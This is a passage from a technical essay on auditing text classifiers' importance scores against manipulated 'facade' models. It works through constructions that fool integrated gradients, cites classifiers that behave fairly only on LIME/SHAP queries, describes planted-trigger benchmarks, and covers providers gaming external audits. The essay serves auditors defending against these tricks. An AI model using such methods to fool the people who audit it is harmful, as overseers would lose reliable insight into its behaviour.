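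An alteration can increase a gradient's norm by adding a component at right angles to the word's embedding. This would mislead AllenNLP's HotFlip, which picks positions by the norm, but it would not change the predicted effect of deleting the word, so a check based only on deletions could miss it. Also testing a few random swaps at each position should expose it.

### Integrated gradients and completeness

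Integrated gradients doesn't rely on the gradient at the text alone. If x is the text, x′ the empty baseline and F the output to explain, the score of token i is

$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} F\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

At each point on the line from x′ to x, the gradient gives the change in output over the next small step. Adding up all the steps gives the whole change, so the scores satisfy

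$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that it makes the size and sign of the scores meaningful. For the invented classifier, each word gets its own score, and these scores add up to 2.1 − (−1) = 3.1.

The altered classifier gets the same scores because the added term is 0 at both ends of the path from the baseline to the text. As b rises from 0 to 1 at each stop word, the term's negative and positive slopes cancel exactly.

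A computer must approximate the integral in a limited number of steps. With ten steps and the gradient taken at the end of each interval, each stop word's score has an error of 0.55. "The" then scores 0.65 and "is" 0.75, ahead of "truly" at 0.5, though "great" still scores highest at 2.0. Taking the gradient at the midpoints reduces the error to −0.025. The interval ends give a larger error because the last one is the real text, where the developer made the slope steep.

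Checking completeness can reveal such errors, since the scores from interval ends add up to 4.2 instead of 3.1. Taking more steps reduces the error at interval ends, to about 0.04 with 128 steps. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) reports that 128 steps were sufficient for an image classifier, using 300 as the reference. Wang and colleagues used ten steps and report that the number made little difference.

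Computing one set of scores takes one forward and one backward pass per step, however long the text is. With ten steps per set of scores, input reduction would take 190 pairs of passes for a 20-word text, compared with 209 forward passes for the leave-one-out version. For a 200-word text, it would take 1,990 pairs, compared with 20,099 forward passes.

### How integrated gradients did against facade models

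Wang and colleagues measured how often a stop word or the first token had the highest integrated-gradients score. For the merged models in the last column, they first fine-tuned the original classifier to have small gradients. All figures are percentages.

| Task and target of the steering | Original | Merged | Merged, small original gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, stop words | 10.0 | 10.0 | 46.7 |
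| Sentiment, first token | 2.2 | 2.8 | 47.8 |
| Inference, stop words | 4.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Inference, first token | 0.3 | 2.5 | 5.6 |
| Biographies, stop words | 2.9 | 6.7 | not tested |
| Question answering, stop words | 7.9 | 13.6 | not tested |

The 10.0 percent is far below the result with the plain gradient, where a stop word ranked first in 97.2 percent of the sentiment texts after merging. The gender bias also stayed visible, with pronouns averaging 0.021 of the importance before merging and 0.023 after, which is 43 and 54 percent above the average token.

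The 46.7 percent result shows that a developer who also shrinks the original gradients can mislead integrated gradients much more. Wang and colleagues don't explain why this worked so much better for sentiment than for inference. A trained facade model need not cancel along the path as neatly as the invented term does, because its training never included the baseline or the points in between. On its own, the sentiment facade ranked a stop word first in 98.7 percent of texts even under integrated gradients. Its scores may have been too small to affect the ranking until the original classifier's scores shrank.

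Wang and colleagues attribute the method's robustness to implementation invariance, the rule that two models with equal outputs on all inputs must get equal scores. This can't be the reason. Sundararajan and colleagues credit plain gradients with the same property, and those failed. "All inputs" includes the points between real texts, where the merged and original models differ. Completeness is a better explanation, but it fixes only the sum of the scores, so a developer can still move importance from one word to another. Suppose the invented classifier computes

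$$s = \sum_i a_i - 1 - 3\,\Big(\sum_i b_i\,(1 - b_i)\Big)\Big(\sum_j a_j\Big)$$

The new term is zero whenever every b is 0 or 1, so the scores of all real texts stay the same. But for "the acting is truly great", integrated gradients now gives 1.55 each to "the" and "is" and exactly 0 to "great", though the total is still 3.1. The plain gradient is also misleading, with a slope of 9.3 in b at each stop word. The leave-one-out scores do not change.

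Anders and colleagues did something similar with real image classifiers. The network whose plain gradient explanation showed the number 42 also showed it with integrated gradients. Passing this check is therefore reassuring only if the developer did not prepare for it.

An auditor could vary the baseline to make the check harder to prepare for, but this also changes the scores of unaltered models. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave most features scores of opposite sign. In the original invented classifier, setting the baseline's *a* value to the vocabulary average, 0.35, makes the scores of "the", "acting" and "is" negative.

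Integrated gradients may also be less informative than it seems, even when nobody has tampered with the model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh masked the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens in a text and had another language model fill the gaps so as to change the classifier's label. If that failed, they masked another tenth, up to half the text. If the scores are good, few tokens should need masking. The table gives the average percentage of tokens they had to mask in 200 sentences from film reviews, for their fine-tuned version of Gemma-2b. Each range covers three gap-filling models.

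| Score | Tokens masked |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 32.2–35.6 |
| Leave-one-out, with the token's embedding set to zero | 33.4–36.6 |
| Gradient-times-input | 40.5–41.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.7–45.8 |
| Random order | 44.3–46.0 |

Integrated gradients did about as well as chance. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used only five steps, which may have hurt its performance, and on news items all the scores were close to random. Still, the leave-one-out scores did well here and also resist altered gradients, so they are the better choice for texts short enough to make computing them practical.

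### Projecting the gradient onto directions in which the data vary

Anders and colleagues propose repairing the gradient by discarding the part perpendicular to the surface on which the data lie, because a manipulator can choose that part freely.

In a loan example where taxes are always 40 percent of income, the manipulated gradient for gender, income and taxes is (0.9, 400.1, −1000). Projecting it onto the directions in which the data vary changes it to about (0.9, 0.09, 0.03). For a woman with an income of 1, this raises gender's share of the importance from 0.1 percent back to 90 percent.

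For images, the surface has to be estimated. Anders and colleagues did this for small pictures of digits and clothing by taking each picture's nearest neighbours in the training data and fitting a flat 30-dimensional surface through them. CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, was too varied for this method, because a photograph's nearest neighbours were not slight variations of it. For CIFAR10, Anders and colleagues instead trained networks to compress and rebuild the photographs, and used those networks to work out how a photograph can vary. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards.

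After projection, the maps of the original and manipulated networks looked much alike and were less noisy than before. Anders and colleagues also trained networks specifically to manipulate the projected maps, but this worked considerably less well than manipulating the ordinary ones. They describe the estimation as computationally demanding and challenging for larger collections such as ImageNet.

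Text poses a more basic problem because real texts are isolated points. There is no surface to project onto, and a strict projection would discard the whole gradient. An auditor could instead fit a surface through the embeddings of similar tokens. In the altered classifier, this works if the only neighbour of "the" is "is", because the two differ only in a and the projection removes the false slope in b. If "acting" is added as a second neighbour, the surface also extends along b, and the projection removes nothing. Real embeddings don't form a smooth surface either, so the choice of neighbours would probably matter a lot. Texts vary by deletions, insertions and swaps, and a forward pass measures the effect of each directly.

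### Fine-tuning or distilling the model

Wang and colleagues suggest that further training might remove the manipulation. An auditor could fine-tune the suspect model on ordinary examples, or distil it by training a new network to imitate its outputs. The new network would copy the predictions, but nothing in its training would push it to match the original model's gradients.

Fine-tuning may leave the alteration in place. In the altered classifier, the factor of 10 multiplies a quantity that is zero for every real text. Changing the factor would not change the loss on any training example, so minimizing the loss would not adjust it as long as the embeddings stay fixed. A trained facade model's outputs are not perfectly uniform, so fine-tuning would affect it somewhat, though perhaps not enough to remove the alteration.

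A bigger problem is that the result is hard to interpret, because both procedures produce a different model, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If "she" scores low before fine-tuning and high afterwards, the training may have removed a facade, or it may have caused the model to start using "she". If the score stays low, there may have been no facade, or it may have survived. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection to tests that retrain a model to judge an explanation method, because when the explanation no longer fits, one can't tell whether the method or the change to the model is at fault.

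Leave-one-out scores can resolve part of the ambiguity. If they are the same before and after fine-tuning but the gradient scores have changed, the original gradients were probably misleading. But an auditor who has leave-one-out scores already knows which single deletions matter, so has little need for the fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues' solution is to test explanation methods on models with a planted trigger, a pattern that controls the prediction, so that the right answer is known. They worked with images, but Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text, in which researchers plant a word as a shortcut, confirm that the model uses it, and see whether a method ranks it near the top. An auditor could add a facade model to such a classifier and see which checks still find the planted word. This would test the checks, but it would not rule out altered gradients in the suspect model.

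### Explainers that use no gradients

LIME and SHAP are widely used methods that need only a model's outputs. For text, LIME deletes many random sets of words, runs the model on each version, and fits a weighted sum that predicts the results, with each word's weight as its score. SHAP averages the effect of adding a word over all combinations of the other words. An exact average for 20 words would take about a million forward passes, so in practice SHAP uses a sample of combinations.

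A related method, Anchors, looks for words whose presence almost guarantees the prediction while the rest of the text varies. This is a stricter test than input reduction, which only shows that a set of words is enough to produce the prediction when the other words are removed.

Wang and colleagues note that altered gradients don't affect any of the three. But in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers that discriminate on real data and switch to a harmless rule when an input looks like the artificial ones that LIME and SHAP generate. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's test on film reviews, a version of SHAP did no better than random order, at 44.1 to 45.9 percent.

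The same trick could work against leave-one-out scores and input reduction, since texts with missing words are often easy to recognise. Word replacements are harder to detect when the result is still an ordinary sentence. To test for gender bias in the biographies, an auditor can change "she" to "he" throughout and compare the model's two outputs. This takes two forward passes per biography, and a model that behaved differently on the edited biographies might also do so on real ones.

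### How far audits by explanation can be trusted

Nobody has established whether one model could defeat every kind of explanation at once. Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. But disagreement between methods is weak evidence of manipulation, because methods also disagree on unmanipulated models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on such models in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. An auditor also needs a trusted model here to know how much disagreement is normal.

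Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and call explanations made after the fact "structurally incapable" of certifying a fair decision process. Their argument concerns methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs. A developer can build a model that behaves like an unfair classifier on the data it receives in use but like a fair one on the auditor's queries, so that the explanations look fair.

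The construction works only if the model can tell the auditor's queries from ordinary data. That is a reasonable assumption for LIME, but much less so for an auditor who submits complete, natural biographies. The conclusion that queries cannot prove a model fair is right, since no finite set of queries covers every text. But an auditor can still find unfairness. If changing "she" to "he" often changes the label, the model relies on the pronoun, whatever its explanations look like.

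*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies one condition to both producing an explanation and testing it with a limited number of queries. At either stage, the auditor cannot distinguish two models that give the same answers to all the queries. More forward passes narrow down the possible models, but never to just one.

EU laws such as the AI Act and the Digital Services Act increasingly require outside audits. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) reviews how companies can interfere with these audits by biasing the data they hand over, disguising explanations or changing outputs for the auditor. Companies can game fairness measures more easily when they can anticipate the test. This is a reason for auditors to keep the audit texts secret and to ask for the model itself, so that the company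 can't answer their queries selectively.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use importance scores. It includes the exact output explained, the baseline, the number of steps or samples, and at least one test of whether the scores match the model's behaviour. Input reduction and HotFlip need a few more details, because small choices can change their results completely:

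- **The score.** A report should give the formula, say whether it is signed, and name the label and the output it refers to, such as the loss or a score before softmax.
- **The rules for words.** Readers need to know whether the method could delete or replace stop words. If it could not, their survival means nothing.
- **The search.** This covers the beam size, how the program breaks ties and, for HotFlip, whether it chose the position first and how many candidates it tested.
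- **Random controls.** For HotFlip these are random swaps at the same positions. For input reduction they are random texts of the same length as the reduced input.
- **Forward passes.** The report should give the label and confidence after every edit, and for HotFlip the estimated and actual change side by side.

Random controls are cheap and can change how a result looks. In the altered classifier, "the is great" keeps the label "positive", but so do six of the ten three-word texts that deletion can produce from "the acting is truly great". Of the five single words, only "great" does. A full report on that example could read as follows:

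A classifier labels the text "the acting is truly great" positive with confidence 0.89. Input reduction shortens it to "the is great", which keeps the label with confidence 0.79. This run used signed gradient-times-input scores, computed on the loss for the predicted label, with a beam size of one. Stop words could be deleted, and there were no ties. In the random control, 6 of 10 three-word texts keep the label. Repeating the reduction with leave-one-out scores leaves only "great", with confidence 0.73, and 1 of 5 single words keeps the label.
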